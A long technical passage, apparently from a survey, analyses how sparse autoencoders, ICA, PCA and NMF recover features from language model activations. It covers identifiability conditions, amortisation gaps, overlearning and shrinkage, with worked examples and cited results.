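At μ = 0.15, the right-hand side is 3.83, so the guarantee covers at most three active features, but SAEs for language models typically allow dozens. No arrangement of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions can raise that limit above 15 because, by the Welch bound, their coherence must be at least 0.033.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It covers the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as the largest one and all the overlaps add up in the worst way. In 768 dimensions, any 768 randomly chosen directions are linearly independent with probability 1. A random dictionary therefore has a spark of 769, and without noise every code with up to 384 active features is unique, however high the coherence. The limit of 384 is too optimistic in practice, because some of those codes produce such similar activations that a tiny amount of noise would hide the difference.

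Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It shows that when K of N features are active at a time and the feature directions are random, stable recovery is typically possible if the number of dimensions is at least a constant times K log(N/K).

### When the dictionary is also unknown

So far, the directions have been given. An SAE has to learn them, so the data must meet further conditions. For example, if two features always occur together in the same proportion, the data contain only their sum.

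Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give conditions under which two SAEs trained on the same data end up with nearly the same directions and scores. The reconstruction error has to be small, the features have to occur in varied combinations, and the dictionary has to satisfy an approximate restricted isometry property. The exact version of that property is

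(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sparse z. It means that small groups of columns behave almost as if they were perpendicular. Checking every group is impossible, so Nelson and colleagues require the property only for pairs of firing patterns that occur in the data.

They also prove that, even with stable directions, some dictionaries allow two encoders to reconstruct the data equally well while firing different latents. Their results on Pythia-160M, a small language model, are consistent with this. After they matched the latents of two TopK SAEs, the average cosine similarity between matched directions was 0.81, but only about 40% of the latents that fired in either SAE on a given activation fired in both.

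Agreement between runs is a weaker test than recovery, since two SAEs could be wrong in the same way. Disagreement is more informative, because two different sets of features cannot both be the network's features.

### Whether an encoder can compute the answer

Even when a unique code exists, an SAE may be unable to find it. Classical sparse coding searches for the best scores separately for each activation, often in many steps, whereas an SAE's encoder computes its scores in one step. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's scores and the best ones.

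The three directions 120° apart from the first section show why the gap exists. Let them be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), with at most two features on and no negative strengths. Every point in the plane then has exactly one code. For an activation (x₁, x₂), the first feature's strength is

x₁ + |x₂|/√3

where this is positive, and 0 elsewhere. The absolute value puts a crease in the function along the line x₂ = 0, where the first feature is active. A latent that computes ReLU(w·x + b) has only one crease, at the boundary where it turns on. No choice of w and b can therefore give the right strength everywhere. Adding one more layer to the encoder solves the problem, because |x₂| = ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂).

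O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. If at least two features can be active at once, there are more features than dimensions, and the feature directions satisfy the restricted isometry property, then a one-step encoder cannot recover every sparse code, but a slower method can.

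One test used artificial data with 16 features, 3 of them active at a time, in 8 dimensions. With the true directions supplied, the scores from an encoder with a hidden layer had a nearly 10% higher correlation with the true strengths than the SAE's scores did. A search for the best scores on each activation did better still. The gap between the SAE and these methods was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

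Nelson and colleagues tested whether SAEs disagree between runs because they learn different directions or because their encoders use those directions differently. They generated data in 768 dimensions from 4,096 random directions, with 40 active at a time and strengths of either sign. They then trained SAEs that allowed negative scores and compared pairs of runs. The learned directions had an average cosine of 0.935 between runs, but the firing patterns overlapped by only 49%. Replacing the encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, a classical solver that adds one direction at a time, raised the overlap to 91% with the same dictionaries, so most of the disagreement came from the encoder. SAEs with a five-step encoder reached an overlap of 99.7%.

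The same fix failed on Pythia-160M. It lowered the reconstruction error, but the overlap fell from 53% to 38%. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the larger encoder. Another possible explanation is that these activations have no unique sparse code. In the SAEs that allowed negative scores, the classical solver, which needs no training, also gave less overlap than the one-step encoder (40% compared with 63%). However, the dictionaries differed somewhat between runs, which could account for part of the lower overlap.

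Researchers also disagree about whether a stronger encoder is desirable. Bricken and colleagues worried that it could find features that the network cannot access. O'Neill and colleagues consider it excessive to restrict the encoder for this reason, because the activations result from many layers of computation. On GPT-2 Small, GPT-4o could predict the behaviour of latents from short descriptions better when the encoder had a hidden layer, with a median score of 0.83 compared with about 0.6 for the SAE. This shows that those latents were easier to describe, but not that the network uses them. Bricken and colleagues' worry is partly justified, because a single neuron in the next layer also computes a one-step function of its input and so has the same limit as an SAE latent, although several layers together do not.

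### What recovery theorems for SAEs assume

A one-step encoder can still be accurate for most activations. *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) showed that it recovers the strengths approximately, with high probability, if the features' directions barely overlap, the strengths are independent, bounded and non-negative, and the encoder's offsets correct for the average activation. Accuracy improves as the features become sparser. This result is compatible with the amortisation gap, which concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code.

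In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived an optimal solution for a sparse autoencoder and found that it generally recovers all features only when they are so sparse that almost every activation has at most one active feature. Their proof assumes independent features whose directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. It also assumes that the autoencoder uses the same matrix for encoding and decoding, with no offsets and no sparsity penalty.

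One of their examples uses three directions at 120° to each other with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, for which the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The three directions sum to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation, and no decomposition could distinguish the two cases. The network has already lost 0.3 from each feature. The encoder causes only the further drops, from 0.4 to 0.3 and from 0.2 to 0.

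In another example, two features with opposite directions have strengths 1.0 and 0.8, and the SAE returns 0.2 and 0. The entire loss occurs in the network, because the activation contains only the difference between the two strengths. Cui and colleagues conclude that complete separation is impossible at realistic sparsity. Their theorems support this for the simplified SAE but do not cover separate encoder weights, offsets or multistep encoders.

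In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved that a training method called bias adaptation recovers the direction of every feature under suitable conditions. The method adjusts each latent's offset so that the latent fires at a chosen frequency. The ICLR version of the paper (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the method's success to "neuron resonance", meaning that latents reliably learn a feature when they fire about as often as the feature occurs.

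The 2025 preprint's theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each activation contains only a few features, with non-negative strengths, and the number does not grow with the total number of features.
- The features' directions are random, so they overlap little.
- All features are about equally common, and each is sometimes strong.
- Any two features rarely occur together. Of the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contain another must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.
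- The SAE has enough latents, and its offsets are fixed within a certain range.

The proof also assumes that latents do not influence one another during training, which makes the required width very large. With three equally strong features per activation, the proof requires roughly n^2.5 latents or more for n features, which is over a million for 256 features. In simulations where latents could interact, Chen and colleagues recovered 256 features with only 2,048 latents when co-occurrence was low. Recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, so the limit on co-occurrence seems to matter in practice as well as in the proof. The guarantee covers the directions of the features but not the size of their scores.

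### Features that occur together

The co-occurrence limit is about 6% for 256 features and 0.1% for a million. Features with related meanings will often exceed the limit. For example, a text about contract law is always about law, so the share for that pair is 100%, whatever the number of features.

Such hierarchies violate independence and also create a problem for sparsity. If "contract law" never occurs without "law", a dictionary can represent both with a single direction along their sum. This needs one active latent where the true features need two, so the sparsest description is wrong, and absorption is one result. The coherence guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it only ensures that the code is unique for a given dictionary, and the sum belongs to a different dictionary.

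NMF does no better when a specific feature appears only alongside a general one. The specific feature never appears alone, so no data lie along its edge of the cone. PCA and ICA would return uncorrelated components, but the two features are necessarily correlated unless the general feature is always on. How much this matters for components from real language models depends on how strong the correlations are.

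Extreme crowding may make the representation itself nonlinear. Zhou and Klindt consider a classifier whose labels depend on a certain number of independent combinations of the underlying variables. If the layer has at least that many dimensions, the best representation is linear as far as the labels are concerned. With fewer dimensions, it is generally nonlinear. They tested this with eight combinations and layers of two to ten dimensions. Nonlinear encoders did better than linear ones below eight dimensions, and both were almost perfect at eight or more. The result concerns ideal classifiers and does not show whether a language model has enough dimensions for its best representation to be linear.

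### The geometry each SAE type assumes

SAE designs also differ in which features they can separate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines the region of activation space in which each latent can fire. For a latent to respond to only one concept, that region has to fit the concept's position relative to other concepts.

| SAE type | Where a latent can fire | What this assumes about concepts |
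|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | In a set of pyramid-shaped regions | Concepts differ in angle and occupy the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Concepts are separated by distance |

SpaDE is a design of their own, in which the scores depend on the distance between the activation and a set of learned points.

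One experiment tested the flat boundary on clusters of points in a plane, some near the origin and others further out. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never exceeded 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both clusters, and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

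Another test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. A TopK SAE reproduced 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. Since k is the same for every activation, a value large enough for the 126-dimensional cluster activates far too many latents for the 6-dimensional one. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adapted better because they can vary the number of active latents.

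These clusters are mutually exclusive, whereas features in superposition can occur together. A cluster is also not a direction with a strength, so the tests mainly show what happens when the linear representation hypothesis is false or incomplete. Hindupur and colleagues argue that flat boundaries can fail even for concepts that have their own directions. They do not claim that SpaDE is the best choice in general, and SpaDE makes its own assumption about distance.

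### Features with more than one dimension

The days of the week are the main example of a feature that is not a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days in the circle mentioned earlier and the months of the year in a similar one. It also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for calculations such as counting forward from a given day.

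Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 can represent the days of the week in order. Tuesday and Sunday both have a reading of 0.62 along Monday's direction, so that direction alone cannot distinguish them. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane can reproduce all the points. If the days are equally common, the variance is the same in every direction in the plane, so PCA has no basis for preferring one pair. ICA assumes that the two coordinates are independent, but when one is 1, the other must be 0. With non-negative scores, a dictionary needs at least three directions to cover the circle, and it could also use seven, one for each day.

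Seven latents would describe the weekdays faithfully if the days are separate spokes, but would divide a single feature into pieces if position along the circle matters. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the circular reading. Activations for weekdays in ordinary text do not all fall on seven exact points. This could mean the model uses positions between the days, or that the surrounding text shifts all the days in the same way. To tell these apart, the study took tens of thousands of excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced that word with each of the seven days. A shift caused by context should then appear in all seven versions.

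According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), an SAE can still reproduce a curved feature by using a fixed group of latents whose directions together span the space that contains the curve. No single latent corresponds to the feature, so the cosine match of individual latents is the wrong measure. To adapt an injection test, one can move an activation from one point on the curve to another, such as from Monday's position to Tuesday's, and measure how much of that change the whole group reproduces.

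## What principal, independent and non-negative components do to activations

Researchers used PCA to study neural networks long before SAEs existed. Barez and colleagues trace the practice to Elman, who in 1991 applied PCA to the internal states of a small recurrent network to follow how those states changed as the network read a sentence. ICA starts with PCA and adds a rotation, so following one set of activations through ICA shows what both methods keep and lose.

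### From activations to independent components

FastICA, the most widely used ICA algorithm, takes a matrix with one row per activation and d columns. It first subtracts the mean activation from every row. This removes any feature that is always on at the same strength. It also shifts the scores of other features, so a score of zero no longer means that the feature is off. If a feature is on at strength 1 in 10% of activations, its centred strength is 0.9 when it is on and −0.1 when it is off.

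FastICA next whitens the data by rescaling the scores along each PCA direction to variance 1. This step is reversible if all d directions are kept, though it enlarges weak directions and any noise in them. If the analyst asks for only m components, whitening keeps the m directions with the largest variance and discards any part of a feature that lies in the others. PCA stops here and reports the directions themselves, which can blend features or even oscillate in ways that match no feature.

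FastICA then looks for a rotation that makes the scores as non-Gaussian as possible. It starts each component from a random direction w of length 1 and repeats this update on the whitened activations z, rescaling w to length 1 each time:

w_new = E[z G′(w·z)] − E[G″(w·z)] w

G is a function that measures non-Gaussianity. After each update, FastICA makes the directions perpendicular again so that two components do not converge on the same source.

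One choice of G is s⁴/4, which corresponds to excess kurtosis. For a score with mean 0 and variance 1, excess kurtosis is the average fourth power minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and large for scores that are mostly near zero and occasionally extreme. If w has entries w₁ and w₂ along two independent sources with excess kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂, the update turns them into κ₁w₁³ and κ₂w₂³. When the sources have equal kurtosis, each step cubes the ratio w₂/w₁. Starting from (0.8, 0.6), the ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.42, 0.075 and then 0.0004, so three steps are enough to isolate the first source. If the sources are Gaussian, both updated entries are zero, and the direction of w depends only on chance patterns in the sample.

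Kurtosis-based independent component analysis is well suited to rare features. A feature that is either off or on at a fixed strength has an excess kurtosis of about 95 if it is on in 1% of activations, about 5 at 10%, and about zero at 21%, where the update can't detect it. Most users prefer G(s) = log cosh(s), which is less sensitive to outliers. With this function, there is still a frequency at which the update can't detect the feature, but it is a different one.

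No choice of G lets FastICA recover every feature when there are more features than dimensions. In the earlier example of three features 120° apart in a plane, if the features are now equally common, equally strong and independent, the excess kurtosis along a direction is proportional to the sum of the fourth powers of its cosines with the three features. This sum is 1 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 1.125 along the first feature, 0 + 9/16 + 9/16 = 1.125 at right angles to it, and the same in every other direction, so kurtosis can't distinguish the features' directions from any others. Another G might distinguish them, but FastICA would still return two perpendicular components here, and no such pair can match more than one of the three features.

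### How ICA differs from PCA in an injection test

ICA rotates the whitened scores, which changes how the activation is divided between components but not the sum of the components. ICA with m components therefore gives exactly the same reconstruction as PCA with m components. In a frozen injection test, the two methods have the same gain and the same leakage between directions for every signal.

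The methods differ in leakage between components. Each ICA component has a reading direction, which computes its score, and a writing direction, which is what it contributes to the activation. If ICA succeeds on the French and law example, its writing directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and its reading direction for French is (1, −0.75). That reading direction is at right angles to law, so injecting law leaves the French score unchanged, whereas PCA split the change 80/20 between two components. A cosine match has to use the writing direction, because the reading direction has a cosine of only 0.8 with French even though the separation is perfect.

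### ICA on three language models

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) fitted FastICA to the residual streams of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they collected a million activations at random token positions in a public set of 10,000 documents. They also fitted FastICA to the models' token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token before the model incorporates context.

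Standard FastICA often failed to converge on these data. Its usual stopping rule requires every component to have almost stopped turning, and with raw activations only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers met it. Liu and Han made three changes:

- They divided each activation by its length before centring, because a few tokens have extremely long activations that dominate the fit. This raised the number of accepted layers to 8.
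- They also accepted a layer if 95% of its components had settled, and marked the rest as unstable. This raised the number to 10 and, together with the first change, cut the total number of iterations by 21.5%.
- If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again, down to a minimum of 16.

The first change discards information about strength. French at strength 2 and French at strength 4 both become (1, 0). French and law together, each at strength 2, give (3.2, 1.6), which has length 3.58, so after normalisation each feature has strength 0.56. Adding law therefore lowers French from 1 to 0.56. An analyst who stores the lengths can restore the activations afterwards, but FastICA's components will still have been fitted to data in which every feature's strength depends on all the others.

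The third change discards weak directions, which seems to have been common for Gemma. Liu and Han list 47 randomly sampled components from Gemma's residual stream. Each layer has 2,304 dimensions, but none of the sampled components is numbered above 890. This suggests that most of these layers ended up with at most half the full number of components.

### What people and benchmarks found in the components

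Annotators labelled 50 random components per model to test whether the components were interpretable. They gave a usable label to 142 of the 150 and were highly confident about 127. A second expert then wrote new prompts that should or should not activate each of the 127, and found 121 labels supported, 6 partly supported and none wrong. One GPT-2 component labelled "after" scored about −22 on two new sentences containing that word. Replacing "after" with "when" or "through" gave scores of −1.0 and 1.5.

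These checks show that many components respond selectively to what their labels describe, which limits how badly mixed they can be. They don't show whether a component responds every time its feature occurs, whether its scores are proportional to the feature's strength, or which features have no component. The annotators also labelled only one side of each component, although ICA scores can be positive or negative and the two sides may respond to different patterns.

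The labels also suggest that ICA is biased towards features that depend on little context. Liu and Han measured how many of the preceding tokens a component needs to respond as it does with the full text. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need fewer tokens, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. The most strongly non-Gaussian components are thus mostly detectors for particular words or short phrases. Features that depend on a longer passage tend to be less strongly non-Gaussian, so they score lower on what ICA maximises.

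Liu and Han also used two tests from SAEBench, a benchmark suite for SAEs. One is sparse probing, in which a classifier must recognise a labelled category, such as world news, from only the k components that best separate it from other categories. Averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. ICA and PCA contain the same information when all components are kept, so ICA's advantage at small k means it concentrates the information in fewer components. But the classifier can combine the k components to undo mixing, so a good score does not show that any single component matches a feature.

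Targeted probe perturbation, roughly an injection test in reverse, removes the N components most associated with one category and measures how much that category's classifier degrades compared with the classifiers for other categories. Degradation in the other classifiers corresponds to leakage. ICA did better than the SAEs at small and moderate N, but the SAEs matched or overtook it at larger N. The categories are broad topics, though, and each may involve many features. Liu and Han warn against relying on this test alone because later work found it sensitive to benchmark settings.

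### Agreement with SAEs, and the earlier verdict on ICA

ICA and SAE directions only partly overlap. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE decoder direction with the highest absolute cosine. In the labelled samples, the median of these cosines was 0.42 to 0.44, depending on the model, and the highest were 0.68 to 0.75. The lowest were 0.08 to 0.10, below the value of about 0.15 expected for a random direction's best cosine with 30,000 other random directions in 768 dimensions. Low agreement may mean that the SAE missed a feature or split it among several latents, or that ICA blended several features into one component.

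On individual sentences, SAE latents usually peaked at one token, while some ICA components stayed active across related words such as "bank", "deposit" and "cash". Liu and Han suggest that these components track context. However, an ICA score has no threshold, so it also picks up every feature whose direction overlaps with the reading direction. A component for "bank" with some interference from "deposit" and "cash" would show much the same pattern of activity.

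Huben and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached a less favourable verdict on ICA in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, finding SAE latents more interpretable than the components of classical methods. According to Liu and Han, the ICA baseline in that paper was the standard FastICA from scikit-learn, a general-purpose software library. Its convergence failures on raw activations make it a weak baseline, but they do not reverse the verdict, because Liu and Han measured quality differently.

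The main limitation Liu and Han acknowledge is that ICA gives few components, so they recommend it as a first look before training an SAE. When a layer has fewer components than dimensions, any edit to its activations also relies on an incomplete reconstruction. Liu and Han studied only the state of the residual stream, not what each layer adds to it. Refitting ICA takes far less compute than training an SAE, and the Gemma Scope SAEs needed 4 to 16 billion tokens each. An experimenter could therefore run the refitted injection test on ICA with many different signals.

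### Spikes from too few activations

ICA can find strongly non-Gaussian components in data that contain none. *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* (Särelä and Vigário, 2003) describes this in artificial signals and magnetic recordings of the brain. With too few samples or a lot of noise, ICA returned spikes, meaning scores close to zero almost everywhere and very large at one point. *Suppression of overlearning in independent component analysis* (Sebek, Bortel and Sovka, 2018) addresses the same problem in electrical recordings from the scalp, where it arises when a recording is too short for its number of channels.

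If n activations of pure Gaussian noise are whitened to m dimensions, a typical one has a squared length of about m, because each of its m scores has variance 1. If w points at that activation, its score along w is about √m, while the other activations' scores along w still look roughly Gaussian. This one activation adds about (√m)⁴/n = m²/n to the average fourth power of the scores, and so raises the excess kurtosis by about m²/n. This increase is negligible only if n is much larger than m², not just larger than m.

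| Activations (n) | Components (m) | Excess kurtosis of a chance spike (m²/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 768 | 590 |
| 8,000 | 385 | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 768 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,304 | 5.3 |

Unusually long activations make this worse. If an activation's squared length after whitening is ten times the typical value, its spike is a hundred times as large. This may be part of why dividing by length helped Liu and Han.

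FastICA can converge even when it overlearns. Liu and Han also fitted it to smaller samples of GPT-2 activations. After normalisation, 9 of 12 layers met the strict convergence rule with 1,000 activations, compared with 8 with a million, and FastICA needed fewer iterations. With 1,000 activations in 768 dimensions, FastICA can give almost any single activation its own component, and it easily converges to such solutions.

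The million-activation fits are much less likely to reflect chance. Most of the labelled components have an excess kurtosis well above the chance values in the table, and many are above 20. The responses to new prompts are stronger evidence, since a component fitted to one chance activation would not respond consistently to text written afterwards to match its label.

Särelä and Vigário describe a second type of overlearning that requires extra modelling to fix. If slow fluctuations dominate the signal, the spurious components look like broad bumps instead of spikes. Something similar might happen with language model activations, because those from the same document share a topic and a style. A million activations from 10,000 documents is about 100 per document, so a component could fit one unusual document instead of a general feature. Splitting the data by document rather than by token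 would be a better check for this.

### A planted direction

In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) in effect ran an injection test on FastICA. They generated d-dimensional Gaussian data and added a signal, randomly +1 or −1, along one direction. Whitening then gave every direction the same variance, so PCA could not find the signal. They measured the cosine between the planted direction and the direction FastICA returned.

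With d² samples, FastICA failed completely, and the cosine stayed near 1/√d, as is typical for a random direction. With slightly more than d³ samples the results fluctuated widely, and with d⁴ it found the signal within a few steps. Ricci and colleagues also proved that a single FastICA update needs at least on the order of d⁴ samples. Other efficient algorithms can work with about d², so FastICA's high sample requirement comes mostly from the algorithm and not from the data.

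For GPT-2's 768 dimensions, d² is about 590,000 and d⁴ is about 350 billion, so a million activations would be far too few for a signal like this one. But a ±1 signal is only mildly non-Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis between −2 and 0 once noise is added. Ricci and colleagues found that FastICA recovered a direction with about d² samples on patches of real photographs, which are much less Gaussian. Liu and Han's components have high kurtosis, which suggests that activations are closer to the photographs. ICA is still most likely to miss features that are common or only weakly non-Gaussian, and more data would help to recover them.

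### Four methods on the same activations

In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) compared four classical decomposition methods: singular value decomposition (SVD, which here is PCA without centring), ICA, NMF and Semi-NMF. They applied each method to the outputs of MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token position separately, in seven small language models, at eight stages of training and six layers per model. Each method returned the same number of components, about half the layer's width.

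Bernas and colleagues then gave each component a weight between 0 and 1, with a penalty of 0.001 times the sum of the weights. They chose one set of weights to reproduce the activations and another to preserve the model's predictions, along with others not relevant here. Finally, they put the weighted reconstruction back into the model and measured the change in its predictions as a share of its original prediction error. The table gives the median over the seven models.

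| Method | Weight kept, to reproduce activations | Change in predictions | Weight kept, to preserve predictions | Change in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 45% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| ICA | 72% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| NMF | 100% | 1.2% | 11.6% | 3.1% |
| Semi-NMF | 73% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 2.1% |

SVD needs the least weight to reproduce activations because its perpendicular directions capture as much of them as any method can with the same number of components. ICA covers nearly the same space but spreads the activations more evenly over its components, so dropping any one of them loses more. SVD's advantage here therefore doesn't show whether its components match features.

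The penalty also affects weak features. When components are perpendicular, it outweighs the benefit of including any component that contributes less than 0.05% of the variance, and the best weight for a component that contributes 0.1% is only 0.5. So a rare feature with its own component would be lost or halved in strength, even if the decomposition had recovered it perfectly.

Non-negativity has a different drawback. To apply NMF, Bernas and colleagues shifted the activations to make every entry non-negative, then subtracted the shift afterwards. If an entry ranges from −3 to 3, the shift turns 0 into 3, so the components have to add up to 3 to represent zero. Removing a component then pushes the entry towards −3, since the others cannot cancel the change. This probably explains why NMF keeps almost all its weight when it has to reproduce activations. Semi-NMF avoids the shift, but its scores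 still cannot be negative, so a property that varies in both directions around zero needs two components with opposite directions.

With the second set of weights, the selected components typically reproduced only about 4% of the activations' variance, yet predictions hardly changed. In ModernCamemBERT, a French model, the median weight kept for ICA was 0.0% and the change in predictions was 0.6%. With all weights at zero, the ICA reconstruction is the mean activation, so the prediction being tested barely depended on this layer's output. In such cases, preserving predictions is not evidence that the components are right.

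Bernas and colleagues do not present their results as a general ranking, and they used one random seed and one penalty. ICA may also have overlearned, because they fitted at most 8,000 activations. For OLMo-1B, with 1,025 components, a chance spike would have an excess kurtosis of about 130. They tested on new activations, but that does not rule out overlearning, because ICA's full reconstruction is the same for every rotation, including one fitted to noise. A random rotation of the same whitened data would be a useful control. If it needed no more weight than ICA for the same change in predictions, searching for independent components would have contributed nothing to the result.

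## How sparse autoencoders change the strength of a feature

An SAE can reconstruct a feature at the wrong strength even when it has learned the feature's direction exactly. For the original L1 design, a short calculation from the training objective gives the size of this error. Later designs remove most of the bias, but the ratio of reconstructed to true strength can still depend on the feature's strength and on which other features are active.

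### One isolated feature

Suppose an activation contains a single feature at strength a, and the SAE has a latent with exactly the feature's direction. Ignoring the decoder's offset, the squared residual is (a − z)², where z is the latent's score. The L1 penalty adds λz, so training looks for the z ≥ 0 that minimises

(a − z)² + λz

The slope of this expression is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. If a is below λ/2, the slope is positive for every allowed z, and the best score is 0. Together, the two cases give

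z = max(a − λ/2, 0)

A sparsity penalty of λ reduces a feature's strength from a to a − λ/2, or to 0 if the result would be negative, which statisticians call soft thresholding. A ReLU encoder can do this exactly by computing a and adding an offset of −λ/2. With λ = 0.4, strengths of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.15 become 0.8, 0.1 and 0, so the gains (output divided by input) are 0.8, 0.33 and 0. Above the threshold, the gain is 1 − λ/(2a), which approaches 1 as a increases. The decoder can't reverse the shrinkage because its directions have a fixed length of 1.

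Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived this constant loss in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*. They called it feature suppression, but most later work calls it shrinkage.

A frozen injection test detects shrinkage only if the experimenter injects the feature where it is off. If the feature is already on, the gain is 1, as in the earlier example of an encoder that subtracts 0.5.

The SAE subtracts λ/2 from each latent separately, so variation spread over many directions loses the most. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) models reasoning activations as a stable part along one direction plus a random part spread evenly over many others, all at right angles to each other. Suppose each part has a length of about 1, the random part covers 100 directions with one latent each, and λ/2 is 0.2. The random part then typically measures about 0.1 along each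 direction, half the amount subtracted. The SAE recovers the stable part at 0.8 but sets about 98% of the random part's latents to zero, so an analyst would see one steady feature and almost none of the variation around it.

### Thresholds and rankings

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU SAEs with a fixed penalty λ for each latent that fires, regardless of how strongly. For an isolated feature of strength a, firing at full strength adds λ to the loss, while staying silent adds a². The best latent therefore fires only if a is above √λ, and then outputs a in full. A penalty of 0.04 puts the threshold at 0.2, the same as in the L1 example.

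JumpReLU also helps with interference, which often makes a latent's reading slightly positive when its feature is off. A ReLU encoder can remove these false readings by lowering its offset, but this lowers the correct readings too. JumpReLU sets readings below its threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged, including any interference they contain.

The jump at the threshold can push the gain above 1. If a feature has a strength of 0.15 and the threshold is 0.2, injecting another 0.1 raises the score from 0 to 0.25, for a gain of 2.5.

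A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty. It reconstructs an isolated feature at full strength, however weak the feature is, as long as the feature's latent is among the k largest. If k other latents are larger, the autoencoder leaves the feature out. The table compares the scores for an isolated feature with those for a feature left out this way.

| SAE type | Strength 1.0 | Strength 0.3 | Strength 0.15 |
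|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| TopK, fewer than k stronger readings | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| TopK, at least k stronger readings | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Injecting a feature into a TopK SAE can also remove another one, even when their directions don't overlap. Suppose k = 2 and an activation has two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8, and we inject a third at strength 0.9, with all three at right angles. The injected feature has a gain of 1, but the second feature's score drops from 0.8 to 0 because the SAE keeps only the two highest scores. The leakage therefore has a length of 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89.

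An L1 penalty favors reconstructing a direction with one latent instead of several, a benefit that TopK loses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a single dominant direction in the activations. One latent along that direction can reconstruct it, but so can several latents at an angle to it if their perpendicular components cancel. For example, two latents at 60° on either side of the direction, each with score a, add up to a along it. The residual is zero in both cases, so TopK does not favor the single latent if k leaves room for two. An L1 penalty does, because the pair has a total score of 2a and the single latent has a score of a. Adding such a penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2 made important features more reproducible between training runs.

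### Measuring and correcting shrinkage

Wright and Sharkey looked for shrinkage in Pythia-70m, a small language model, by comparing the lengths of activations and their reconstructions. In all but the last layer, the reconstructions from their L1 SAEs were on average 84–89% as long as the activations.

This comparison overstates shrinkage because a reconstruction is also too short when features are missing. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced a better measure, the relative reconstruction bias:

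γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂ · x]

Dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the smallest squared residual that rescaling can achieve. A γ of 1 means no overall bias, and shrinkage gives a γ below 1. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, reconstructing French at (2, 0) as (1.5, 0) gives γ = 0.75. Reconstructing law at (1.2, 1.6) as (1.2, 0) gives γ = 1. This reconstruction is only 60% as long as the activation, but it already has the right length along its own direction, so rescaling it would not reduce the residual.

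γ depends mostly on strong features. If isolated features with strengths 1.0, 0.3 and 0.15 are equally common, the L1 SAE above has γ = 0.78. This is close to the strongest feature's gain, even though the weakest feature has disappeared from the reconstruction.

To correct shrinkage after training, Wright and Sharkey froze the encoder, gave each latent an adjustable scale, and trained the scales and decoder without the penalty. This reduced the reconstruction error by 9%. Replacing activations with reconstructions worsens the language model's predictions, which raises its perplexity, and the correction removed 24% of that increase. When they also trained the encoder, far more latents fired.

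The derivation predicts that shrinkage does not depend on how common a feature is, but latents that fired more often needed larger corrections. One possible reason is the decoder's offset, which the derivation leaves out. The penalty does not apply to the offset, so the offset can learn to supply part of a common feature to every activation. For a feature that is on at strength 1 in half of all activations, with λ = 0.4, the best offset along its direction is 0.2, which lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6. At a frequency of 1%, the score is still 0.798, so the offset cannot explain differences among rare features.

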